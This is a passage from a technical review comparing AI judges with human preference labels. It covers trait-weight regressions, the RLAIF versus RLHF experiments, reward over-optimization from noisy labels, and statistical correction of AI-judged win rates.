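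Traits also overlap, since longer responses tend to have more headings and bullet points. Suppose the formatted response was the longer one in 80 of the 100 pairs that differ in formatting, and the judge chose it in 64 of them (80%). In the other 20 pairs the formatted response was shorter, and the judge chose it in only 6 (30%). The judge seems to be responding mostly to length. Logistic regression, which predicts a choice from several traits at once, can estimate how much each trait matters. If both traits add to the log-odds of choosing a response, these percentages give length a weight of 1.12 and formatting 0.27. Between two responses of equal length, the judge would choose the formatted one about 57% of the time, well below the 70% in the table.

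### Traits in code that developers and judges weigh differently

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (March 2026) applies this kind of regression to code, with a method called TRACE. The researchers took about 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completions in an editor, chat answers, and edits that a user had requested. In each pair, a developer had chosen between two models' outputs. GPT-4o proposed traits after reading a sample of the pairs, and three engineers explained their own choices on another sample. The researchers merged the results into ten traits per setting, and GPT-5.1 marked which response showed more of each trait. The researchers then fitted one regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each of 13 judges' choices.

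Subtracting the developers' weight for a trait from a judge's weight gives the gap. If a trait leads developers to choose a response 70% of the time, a gap of −0.5 would lower the judge's rate to 59%, and a gap of −0.92 would lower it to 48%. These are the main gaps for which the 95% interval around the judge's weight excluded the developers' weight:

| Setting | Trait | Judges that gave it less weight | Judges that gave it more weight |
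|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicit, clear code | Prometheus 2 (−0.92), GRM-Gemma-2B (−0.72), Skywork Critic (−0.61), GPT-5 mini (−0.58), GPT-5 (−0.50) | None |
| Completion | Logic that matches the expected behaviour | None | GRM-Gemma-2B (+0.69), PairRM (+0.67), GPT-5 (+0.57), GPT-5 mini (+0.52) |
| Chat | Detail specific to the problem's domain | o3-mini (−0.74), Prometheus 2 (−0.70), GPT-5 mini (−0.63) | None |
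| Chat | Detailed explanation of the code | None | GPT-5 (+0.36), o3-mini (+0.33), GPT-4o (+0.30), Skywork Critic (+0.28) |
| Chat | Completeness and precision | Llama-3.1-70B (−0.61), GPT-4o (−0.39) | Prometheus 2 (+0.94) |
| Edits | Explicit, clear code | DeepSeek-R1 (−0.53), Llama-3.1-70B (−0.43) | Skywork Critic (+0.49) |

In one completion task, a developer needed a function that counted how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than the current one. The developer chose the version that spelled out the starting case. Of the eight AI judges that gave the same answer in both response orders, five chose the more compact version.

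On completeness in chat and clarity in edits, some judges erred in one direction and some in the other, so AI judges have no common bias there. The gaps that several judges share look more like a general difference between models and developers, but they could come partly from chance or from errors in the developers' weights. The test compares 13 judges on 30 traits, and about 20 of the 390 comparisons would fall outside a 95% interval by chance even if every judge had exactly the developers' weights. The researchers found 35. They also treated the developers' weights as exact, although these come from about 500 choices. If half the pairs differ on a trait, the standard error of its weight is at least 0.13, and because every judge is compared with the same developers' weight, an error in it would look like a bias common to all the judges. Gaps of 0.5 to 0.9 are probably too large to explain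 this way, but the gaps of around 0.3 for code explanation are less secure.

The choice of completions adds another problem. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the developer took the second completion, to exclude developers who accept the first without looking at the other. This also leaves out careful developers who preferred the first. The human weights are meaningful only if the researchers shuffled the order within each pair before fitting, since traits can't be inferred from labels that are all "second".

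A low weight on clear code may mean that developers don't care about it as GPT-5.1 defines it, or that they care a great deal but find clarity in different responses than GPT-5.1 does. An analysis that uses one model's trait scores for everybody can't separate how much people value a trait from which responses they think have it.

### Agreeing about the qualities and disagreeing about the winner

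Cao and colleagues call a judge's view of individual traits its "perception" and the weight it gives them its "prioritization". They had 21 open models, from the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, choose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. To separate perception from prioritization, they also had each model compare the responses on 87 traits, such as specificity, empathy and factual accuracy, one trait at a time and in both orders. A trait verdict counted only if the model picked the same response both times.

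The researchers excluded the two smallest models because both mostly picked whichever response came second. Among the other 19, two judges agreed on 91.9% of the trait comparisons that counted when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of home workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 whose answers were consistent found the first more insightful.

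Seven people showed the same pattern more strongly. They judged 23 response pairs, choosing the better response in each and then answering two or three trait questions. Two people's choices of the better response matched in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%), and their trait answers matched in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). Taken at face value, these results mean that people mostly see the same qualities in the responses and disagree about which quality matters more.

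The selection of cases limits how far this generalises. The researchers chose 21 of the 23 pairs because language models had disagreed about them, and they chose the pairs and trait questions to make the differences between responses easy to inspect. Both choices favour the result they found, because pairs that split models may also split people, and an obvious difference makes a trait question easy to answer. The pattern was reversed on the two control pairs, where people agreed on the better response every time and on the traits in 61 of 72 comparisons (85%). The answers also aren't independent, since the 396 comparisons come from only seven people, and anyone who had already picked a winner may have answered the trait questions to fit. Cao and colleagues say the cases show that the pattern can occur in people but don't estimate how common it is.

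The models' result has a different weakness. Judges answered each trait question twice, and the researchers discarded inconsistent answers, but judges chose the better response only once, so their noisy choices stayed in. When the researchers used only one answer per trait question as well, the difference disappeared, with judges agreeing on 76.5% of trait comparisons and 76.7% of overall choices. The difference partly returned for the 20 traits on which judges were most consistent, where agreement was 81.0%. The original figures are also selective, because when two judges chose different winners, both had a consistent verdict on only 22% of the trait questions. They might well have disagreed about many of the rest.

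Agreement also varies by trait. When the 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed 96% of the time about which response was more verbose, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate and 66% about which had the correct final answer, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that judges who disagree over length usually differ in how much they think it matters, while many disagreements about accuracy come from one judge missing an error.

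Different weights play some part in disagreements among models. Cao and colleagues looked for cases in which two judges agreed on every trait for which both had a consistent verdict, with at least 20 such traits. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of them. Each judge's fitted weights were similar when estimated from separate halves of the data, but they differed between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Replacing a judge's trait verdicts with another model's reduced the accuracy of predicting its choices from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing its weights reduced accuracy to 79.9%. This gives little support for the idea that weights explain most disagreements, though it doesn't prove that trait verdicts matter more, because the two swaps change very different amounts of information.

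A test against labels from outside the group of judges gave a similar result. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual traits and fitted new weights to each dataset's own labels, which came from people, models or benchmarks. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, so the most direct correction for different weights removed only about a sixth of the disagreements. Some of the rest must be noise in the labels, and one set of weights per dataset can't represent people who want brevity for one instruction and detail for another.

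### When principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much room written principles leave in weighing different qualities. They call this room "discretion", a term from legal theory for a judge's freedom to decide when the rules conflict or don't apply.

One study used two datasets of human preference labels, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o decided which response better followed the principle, or that neither did. The principles are in consensus on a pair if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if two favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either. If a user has a headache, for example, "take an aspirin" may be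 more helpful, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts, so the two principles conflict.

Conflicts made up only 15–20% of the pairs. For each conflict, the researchers recorded which principle the labeller's choice supported. They turned these records into a score for each principle, much as the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into rewards. They then ranked the principles for each labeller and counted the share of principle pairs that a model and people ranked in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of principle pairs.

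| Labeller | Choices against a consensus, Anthropic | Choices against a consensus, PKU | Ranking differences from people, Anthropic | Ranking differences from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model trained on the human labels | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |

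Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus "arbitrary", which assumes that GPT-4o read the 21 principles correctly and that the list was complete. GPT-4o's rate of such choices was under 1%, but this mainly shows that it agrees with itself, as the researchers point out. People's rate was 28.9%, and some of that is probably noise. But the reward model trained on their labels went against the consensus nearly as often, and training tends to average out random mistakes. People may therefore have been responding to something consistent that the principles leave out, although an inaccurate reward model could also explain the result.

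In the Anthropic data, people's choices favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, while the three general models ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. Part of this difference may come from the question, because the Anthropic labels were about harmlessness and the prompt for the models asked which response was better. The PKU data shows that the question can affect the ranking. Its annotators also labelled which response was more helpful, and their ranking of the principles under that question differed by 25.6% from their ranking under the general question, about as much as GPT-4o's ranking did. The three models date from 2024, so the specific rankings may no longer hold for current judges.

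On most pairs, the labeller had no conflict to resolve. Ranking the listed principles differently can't change the choice on a consensus pair, so different priorities can't explain the 14–29% of human choices that went against a consensus. Possible explanations include noise, an overlooked error or a value missing from the list.

### Length and familiar text

People and AI judges can easily agree on which response is longer, so length is a good feature for testing whether their preferences differ. In *JudgeProfile*, choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labelled by an AI, but only 27% of the labels in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. The two datasets contain different pairs, so these figures don't show that AI judges like length and benchmark designers dislike it. If a dataset's longer responses are also more correct, any competent labeller will seem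 to favour length. Separating a preference for length from a preference for better answers requires human and AI labels on the same pairs.

In TRACE, which has human and AI labels on the same pairs of code responses, four judges valued detailed and clear explanation in chat more than developers did. TRACE concludes that judges favour longer explanations and developers shorter ones, even though the prompt told the judges not to let length influence them. But detailed and clear explanation is only related to length, and no judge's weight for conciseness, a separate trait in each setting, differed detectably from the developers' weight. The evidence therefore doesn't establish a disagreement about length itself. A developer who already understands the code may find an explanation useless, and a judge can't tell what the developer knows.

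A judge may also favour text that its own model wrote, or text that resembles it, and human labels help to detect this. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in which its own model wrote one response and another model wrote the other, and it prefers its own model's response in 65% of them. If people prefer that model's response in 55% of the pairs, quality as people see it doesn't explain the other ten points. Those points could still come from a general trait such as length, if the model writes long responses and the judge likes long responses from any model. Adding "written by the judge's model" to the regression alongside length and formatting would separate the two explanations. Neither TRACE nor *JudgeProfile* lists authorship among its traits, so a judge's preference for its own model's text could explain part of some of the gaps they report.

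Only AI labels can reflect a judge's preference for its own text, since people wrote neither response, but people and AI judges may both prefer familiar wording. Dsouza and Kovatchev's perplexity labels, which marked the more predictable response as better, agreed moderately well with students' choices. People and AI judges therefore share at least some preference for predictable text, perhaps because fluent writing is easier both to predict and to read.

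### Whether judges are less certain where people are split

If people split evenly on a pair, the most accurate AI label would be close to 0.5. A study of legal texts found that AI models were more likely to express uncertainty when people disagreed. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators read 220 United States Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each question had two substantive answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose the third option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

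This result is partly due to the design. With only three options, three people who all answer differently must include one who chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", so the models were partly agreeing with that person. The models also tended to be more hesitant than people. For most models, the most common mismatch was a person choosing a substantive answer and the model choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say". For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the person and the model choosing opposite answers.

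Classifying a court opinion also differs from choosing between two responses, a task in which the judges in *LLMAdBench* almost never declared an overall tie. A judge's token probabilities, averaged over both response orders to limit the order effect, are a better measure. A researcher could have ten people label each pair, group the pairs by how evenly people split, and compare the judge's average probability across the groups. If the judge gives one response a probability of 0.95 when people split five to five, a reward model trained on its labels will learn a large gap in reward where people have no common preference.

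## Models trained on AI labels compared with models trained on human labels

The number of pairs on which two sets of labels disagree doesn't determine how much the models trained on them will differ. Suppose an AI judge shares people's preferences but answers at random on half the pairs. The reward model will learn reward gaps that have the right sign but are too small, which a smaller KL penalty β can partly correct. Now suppose people choose the longer of two responses 55% of the time and the judge chooses it 75% of the time. The reward model will then score the longer response higher by 0.20 with the human labels and by 1.10 with the AI labels. If the starting model writes the long version half the time and β is 0.5, reinforcement learning raises that share to 60% with the human labels and 90% with the AI labels.

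The direct test is to train two models, one on each set of labels, with the same response pairs, starting model and algorithm, and then have people compare their responses to new instructions. If only the labels differed during training, a clear preference for one model's responses must come from the labels or from chance.

### The experiment at Google

Lee and colleagues ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained the extra-small version of PaLM 2. The supervised baseline for summaries was this model fine-tuned on example summaries, and the baseline for dialogue was a version that Google had already trained to follow instructions. PaLM 2 Large labelled about 92,000 pairs of summaries and over 40,000 pairs for each kind of dialogue, all of which already had human labels. The researchers trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm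 than PPO.

People then ranked the models' responses to each new input from best to worst, without ties. The figures in brackets are the researchers' estimates of the win rates if both responses had been equally long:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF beat the supervised baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF beat the supervised baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
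| RLAIF beat RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Summaries averaged 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the baseline. Adjusting for length in the Bradley–Terry model removes more than half of the reward gap between either trained model and the baseline. It hardly affects the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, because their summaries were about equally long. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither trained model clearly beat the baseline after this adjustment, so the three published tasks are ones on which both kinds of training worked.

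For harmless dialogue, people marked each response as harmless or harmful instead of ranking the responses, because many were equally safe. They judged 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the baseline's. The gap between RLAIF and RLHF is the only clear difference between the two label sources in the experiment. But the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score close to 100%. RLAIF's higher rate could come from better judgement or from more refusals.

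The harmlessness result also shows that agreement with existing human labels can be a poor predictor of how other people will judge the trained model. The reward model trained on human labels matched 72.1% of held-out human labels, and the one trained on AI labels matched 69.7%. Raters of the final responses still preferred the model trained on AI labels. These raters were not the people who had labelled the dataset, and the two groups may have had different ideas of harm.

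RLHF and RLAIF differed in more than the source of their labels. The AI labels were probabilities such as 0.6, while the human labels were 0 or 1. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2, because each kind of label gave slightly better accuracy with a different starting point. An AI judge also helped select the final model for both methods. After each training run, the researchers picked four versions of the model that earned high rewards, asked a language model how often each one beat the baseline, and read a dozen examples before choosing one.

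Models with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read summaries from both models and noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented details, such as an author's age that wasn't in the post. The RLAIF model sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that the author hadn't asked. To check, they had people rank the models' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without telling them which model wrote each summary. The difference between the models wasn't statistically significant, but a test on 70 posts would detect only a large difference.

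### What a tie between the two models can show

Lee and colleagues concluded that RLAIF performs as well as RLHF because people preferred the two about equally, but the test may have been too small to detect a real difference. They collected about 2,000 inputs across all their tests, each with responses from several models, and three people rated the responses to each input. They report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between win rates of 68% and 71%, which would fit about 1,500 ratings per comparison, or three for each of 500 inputs. This estimate is rough because the published win rates are rounded.

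With 1,500 independent ratings, the 95% margin of error on a 50% win rate would be 2.5 points. Ratings of the same responses by three people aren't independent, however, and with only 500 independent ratings the margin would be 4.4 points. The true win rate for either model could therefore be as high as about 54%. In the Bradley–Terry model, 54% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.16, while RLHF's 73% win rate over the baseline corresponds to a gap of 0.99. The experiment rules out a large advantage for human labels on these tasks, but they could still have produced about a sixth more improvement over the baseline than AI labels did. Researchers would need about 4,900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%.

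More ratings wouldn't remove the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning involves random choices, so two runs on the same labels produce different models. The other experiments on summaries suggest that this variation, or variation between groups of raters, is as large as the difference between the label sources:

| Source of the labels | Labels that matched the human annotator's | Reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels | Win rate over the baseline |
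|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 79.3% | 73%, and 74% in another test |
| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, and 67% in another test |
| PaLM 2 Large, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

The same recipe for AI labels gave win rates of 71% in one test and 67% in another, a wider gap than the two points between RLAIF and RLHF. Label quality also doesn't easily explain the differences between rows. Labels from the short prompt agreed with people two points less often than labels from the detailed prompt, and people preferred the detailed-prompt model in 59% of direct comparisons. Yet labels from the extra-small judge, which agreed with people far less often, produced a model that beat the baseline 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues caution that the comparison of prompts involved only two trained models.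 They also conclude from the middle column that a reward model's accuracy may not indicate how useful it is for training.

They also trained a reward model on pooled human and AI labels, without using the human labels to correct the AI ones. The model trained with this reward model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons between the two. Neither result shows a significant difference between the two models. This is only weak evidence that AI labels add nothing to human ones, because the reward model already had tens of thousands of human labels for this task and may have had little left to learn. The researchers suggest using many more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's responses.

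### A simulated crowd

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, collected human and AI labels for the same pairs because they wanted a cheap substitute for crowdworkers, so that researchers could compare training methods using AI labels and pay for human labels only at the end. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples and had it write two responses to each of 10,000 other instructions.

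Sixteen crowdworkers qualified to label the pairs by agreeing with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The labels cost about $3,000. The researchers later removed one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This was probably sensible, because random clicking would match about as often, but it means the researchers chose which human labels to keep partly by their agreement with an AI judge.

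The simulated crowd was a panel of 13 AI annotators, each a different combination of model and prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The researchers told one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. The panel matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a held-out crowdworker. For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the panel's labels at random to imitate the way people contradict themselves. The panel's labels cost $6 per 1,000, or $60 for the whole dataset.

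The simulator's main test was whether it ranked training methods as people would. Dubois and colleagues ranked ten systems twice, once with simulated labels and simulated evaluators, and once with human labels and human evaluators. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Four of the ten systems were ready-made models such as GPT-4, for which only the evaluator changed. Two were supervised models that used no preference labels. The other four had learned from the labels, and they came in the same order both times. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would match by chance one time in 24, so this is encouraging but fairly thin evidence that simulated labels can replace human ones when comparing methods.

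Ranking methods correctly is a different goal from training a good model. To test the second, the researchers trained models with PPO on labels from different sources and had people compare their responses to 805 instructions with Davinci003's:

| Model | Win rate over Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 with human labels | 51% |
| PPO with labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
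| Supervised model before PPO | 44% |
| PPO with the noisy panel's labels | 43% |

The model trained on human labels had the highest win rate, but its 5-point lead over the model trained on GPT-4's labels is borderline evidence that human labels are better. With 805 instructions, the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is about 4.9 points. The model trained on GPT-4's labels has a clearer lead of 7 points over the one trained on the noisy panel's labels. The researchers also tuned PPO separately for the two kinds of label and settled on a KL penalty ten times as strong for human labels as for the panel's, so the labels weren't the only difference between the models.

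### Why noisy labels lead to over-optimization

Noise in the simulated crowd's labels led to over-optimization, as also happened with human labels. This made the crowd a good simulator of human labeling but a poor source of training labels. As training continued, or as best-of-n sampling drew more candidates, the reward model's scores kept rising while the win rate rose and then fell.

Over-optimization happens because every reward model makes mistakes, and optimization favors responses that the model mistakenly scores too high. Suppose people prefer a two-sentence reminder to a one-sentence reminder but hate a ten-sentence one. If the starting model writes ten sentences only once in 200 attempts, few labelled pairs will include such a response, and the reward model may learn that longer is better. The chance that at least one candidate has ten sentences is 2% with best-of-4 sampling, 8%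 with best-of-16, and 99% with best-of-1,024, where the error determines almost every answer. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, the best of 16 responses beat Davinci003 51% of the time when the reward model had learned from human labels, and the best of 1,024 did no better.

Noisy labels give the reward model more errors that PPO can exploit. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't change which response wins on average, but it brings the probabilities closer to 50%. If people prefer a response 60% of the time, it wins in only 55% of the labels after flipping. This halves the difference from 50%, so a reward model needs about four times as many labels to estimate the difference equally well. With 10,000 pairs, the reward model makes errors where it has too few labels.

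Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt are much more consistent. Dubois and colleagues counted how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the panel with flipped labels, and 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can learn such consistent preferences well from 10,000 pairs, so a high score continues to mean that GPT-4 would prefer the response. With GPT-4 labels, the win rate kept rising throughout training, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO. PPO did better with human labels, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4 as a simulator would have chosen the wrong method and trained for too long.

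A further experiment supports the idea that noise caused the decline. The researchers trained reward models on labels with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% flipped, and 25% was the lowest rate at which drawing more candidates eventually reduced the simulated win rate. Using 13 different annotators without flipping any labels didn't cause a decline.

But the result for GPT-4 doesn't show that its labels are safe to optimize. GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the trained models, so its judgements couldn't reveal where its preferences differed from people's. If GPT-4 favoured long answers more than people did, it would keep scoring the model higher even as the answers became too long for people. Dubois and colleagues had people evaluate the model trained on GPT-4's labels only after 30 steps of PPO. The 50% win rate shows that some of the improvement was real, but not whether people would have preferred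 a model trained for longer.

Consistent labels are usually better than realistic ones for training a good model, because randomly flipped labels add no information about what people want and training on them wastes part of the budget. The flips are useful for predicting what will happen with human labels, which are also noisy. This is why adding noise improved the simulator but left the model trained with it no better than it was before training.

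Reward models can also fail because training produces new kinds of response that they haven't learned to score. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues had an AI judge score every response from 1 to 10 during training, without using a reward model. On summaries, people preferred the resulting model to one trained with a reward model in 60% of direct comparisons, although both were trained with the extra-small PaLM 2 as the judge. The estimate fell to 56% after adjusting for length. Direct scoring removes this source of over-optimization, but the judge can still misjudge new kinds of response, and its biases remain.

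### When the evaluator changes the result

The comparison of label sources depends on who evaluates the trained models. Dubois and colleagues had the same 805 instructions evaluated by people and by the simulated panel, this time without the flipped labels. In the table, each figure is the win rate over Davinci003:

| Model | Judged by people | Judged by the simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52.9% | 61.4% |
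| PPO with human labels | 55.1% | – |
| PPO with the noisy panel's labels | 43% | 46.8% |
| Supervised model before PPO | 44.3% | 36.7% |

In the panel's evaluation, PPO with the panel's own labels improved the supervised model by 10 points, but human evaluators found no improvement. Sampling error in the human evaluation could hide a gain of about 4 points, but not one of 10. If Dubois and colleagues had used only AI evaluators, they would have concluded that the noisy panel's labels worked.

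People and the panel also disagreed about PPO and ChatGPT. People slightly preferred the PPO model trained on human labels to ChatGPT, while the panel strongly preferred ChatGPT to the PPO model trained on the panel's labels. The human preference was only 2.2 points, well within the margin of error, so it isn't good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model was better than ChatGPT. The researchers attribute the human preference to length. They had asked ChatGPT for responses under 1,000 characters, and its responses averaged 333, compared with 683 for the PPO model trained on human labels. Both people and the panel preferred the longer response in more than 60% of pairs. Without the length limit, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 89% of the time in a similar automatic evaluation, compared with 44% for the PPO model.

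Bansal and colleagues found that a model does relatively better when evaluators answer the same kind of question as its labellers did. Using the model that supplied the AI labels as the evaluator gives a similar advantage to models trained on those labels. Human evaluators are therefore essential for comparing human and AI labels, although they may favour the model trained on human labels if they share the labellers' preference for longer responses.

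### How much of the gain comes from the labels

When a model trained on AI labels improves greatly over its supervised baseline, the improvement could come from good labels or from a weak baseline. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, open developers often fine-tuned a model on responses by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. The researchers asked what would happen if GPT-4 also wrote the fine-tuning responses.

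They used instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For the usual method, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the instructions. For the other 90%, GPT-4 or Claude chose between a GPT-3.5 response and one from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers trained the fine-tuned model further on these labels with DPO. They compared the result with a model trained only to imitate example responses to all the instructions.

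Training on AI labels after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the win rate over Davinci003 by more than 10 points compared with imitation alone, except for Llama 7B with labels from GPT-4. But simply imitating GPT-4's responses worked as well as or better than this two-step method. When GPT-4 supplied both the example responses and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Results with Claude were similar. The researchers concluded that the gains came almost entirely from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the examples.

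The same AI model supplied the labels and judged the results, with the same prompt. This should have favoured the models trained on its labels, which makes their failure to beat imitation more convincing. But this setup may also have favoured the models that imitated GPT-4, because GPT-4 may rate text that resembles its own more highly. Human evaluators could have separated these effects.

Sharma and colleagues also explain why training on preference labels may improve a model less than training on good examples. Training on labels makes some of the model's existing responses more likely, but it can't easily teach the model to write something it almost never writes. Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer has a reward 1 point higher than all the others. With β = 0.1, the best possible π multiplies the answer's probability by e^10,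 or about 22,000, so the model still writes it only about 2% of the time. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a student whose answers ranked around the 40th percentile did better by imitating a teacher whose answers ranked around the 80th than by training on perfectly accurate preference labels.

In a second experiment, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B were trained on each other's response pairs. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral's was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The win rate therefore depended far more on which model was trained than on which model wrote the responses.

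These limits could also cause RLAIF and RLHF to tie. If the response pairs contain few excellent answers, or the model is too small to improve much, models trained on either set of labels may stop improving at the same level. A tie would then be weak evidence about the quality of the labels. Lee and colleagues trained the smallest model in the PaLM 2 family they used, so this explanation could apply to their experiment.

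Some of their other results conflict with the idea that all the benefit of training comes from a judge stronger than the baseline. On helpful dialogue, the starting model scored its own responses during training, and people preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. Sharma and colleagues make a narrower claim about training on open datasets with AI evaluators, and they found that the gains varied with the model and the evaluator.

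Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so human preference labels may contain information that human examples lack. For a language model, writing an answer may take less computation than comparing two, because comparing requires reading both. A developer who replaces human labelers with a strong AI model should therefore compare training on its labels with training on its own answers, as well as with training on human labels.

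### Comparisons since 2024

Few newer experiments appear to swap human and AI labels on the same pairs, and recent accounts still rely on the results by Lee and colleagues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLAIF competitive "in some settings", and Liu and colleagues write that it can match RLHF on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes the experiment as "validating AI feedback as a substitute". That is too strong, because a tie within about 4 points, for one small model and two everyday tasks, doesn't establish that human and AI labels are interchangeable.

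Several recent experiments have part of the right design:

- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) starts with human annotations on fixed pairs of responses, including which response people preferred and whether each one leaked sensitive information. It compares an AI judge that reads these annotations with a reward model trained on them, using the same training algorithm for both. Both rewards depend on human labels, so the comparison is between two ways of using them.
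- *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) trains models with DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled data and varies which pairs go into the training set. GPT-4.1 evaluates the results, so the experiment can't show which model people would prefer.
- *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) compares DPO on GPT-4's labels with DPO on labels from an automated system that also checks whether responses are correct. The second set gave better models, but people supplied neither set.

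The direct evidence comes from 2023 models and judges. Today's AI judges are much better, which should improve AI labels. Today's models also write better responses, so the differences between two responses may be harder for both humans and AI to judge, and it isn't clear whether this favors human or AI labels.

A new test wouldn't have to be very expensive. At $2 to $3 for a careful human comparison, the 4,900 comparisons needed to detect a two-point difference would cost $10,000 to $15,000. Researchers would also have to pay for the human training labels and for several training runs per label source, because they couldn't separate the effect of the labels from chance with only one run each.

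## Using pairs labelled by both to correct AI labels

People can label a small sample of the pairs that an AI judge has labelled, and the differences on that sample show how far the judge's labels are off on average. Researchers can use the sample to correct a win rate, or even the loss that a model trains on.

### Correcting a win rate

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of responses from models A and B and prefers A's response in 70% of them. The developer draws another 500 pairs at random from the same source and has both the judge and people label them. On these 500 pairs, the judge prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer A 60% of the time. The judge favoured A by 8 points more than people did, so A's corrected win rate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

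The judge's win rate over the 10,000 pairs is the human win rate plus the judge's average error, plus or minus sampling noise. The 500 pairs labelled by both give an estimate of that error, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the human win rate. This works however bad the judge is, provided that the 500 pairs are a random sample from the same source and the judge uses the same prompt for both sets. The correction can't fix individual labels, and it applies only to A and B, because a judge that favours A for its long responses may make a quite different error on a model that writes short ones.

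The same result comes from 60 + (70 − 68). This calculation starts with the human figure and uses the judge's labels to adjust it, because the 500 pairs happened to suit A slightly less well than the 10,000 did.

The correction adds noise of its own. Let a label be 1 if the labeller prefers A and 0 otherwise, with N = 10,000 AI-labelled pairs and n = 500 doubly labelled pairs. The variance of the corrected win rate is

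Var(Ẑ) / N + Var(Ẑ − Z) / n.

With 10,000 pairs, the left-hand term contributes an error of less than half a point. Nearly all the noise comes from the differences between the judge's and people's labels on the 500 pairs labelled by both. If the two disagree on 20% of pairs, Var(Ẑ − Z) is 0.20 − 0.08², or 0.194, and the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 2.0 points. That is only slightly better than the 2.2 points from the 500 human labels alone.

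With 35% disagreement, the standard error rises to about 2.7 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. In this example, the correction helps only when disagreement is below about 24%. Many of the judges in earlier comparisons disagreed with people on around 30% of pairs, so this simple correction would often give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

### Giving the AI labels less weight

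The remedy is to apply only part of the judge's adjustment:

corrected win rate = 60% + λ × (70% − 68%).

With λ = 0 the developer uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 the full correction returns. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the judge's two percentages estimate the same quantity and their difference averages out to zero. The developer can therefore choose λ to minimise the noise. The best value is

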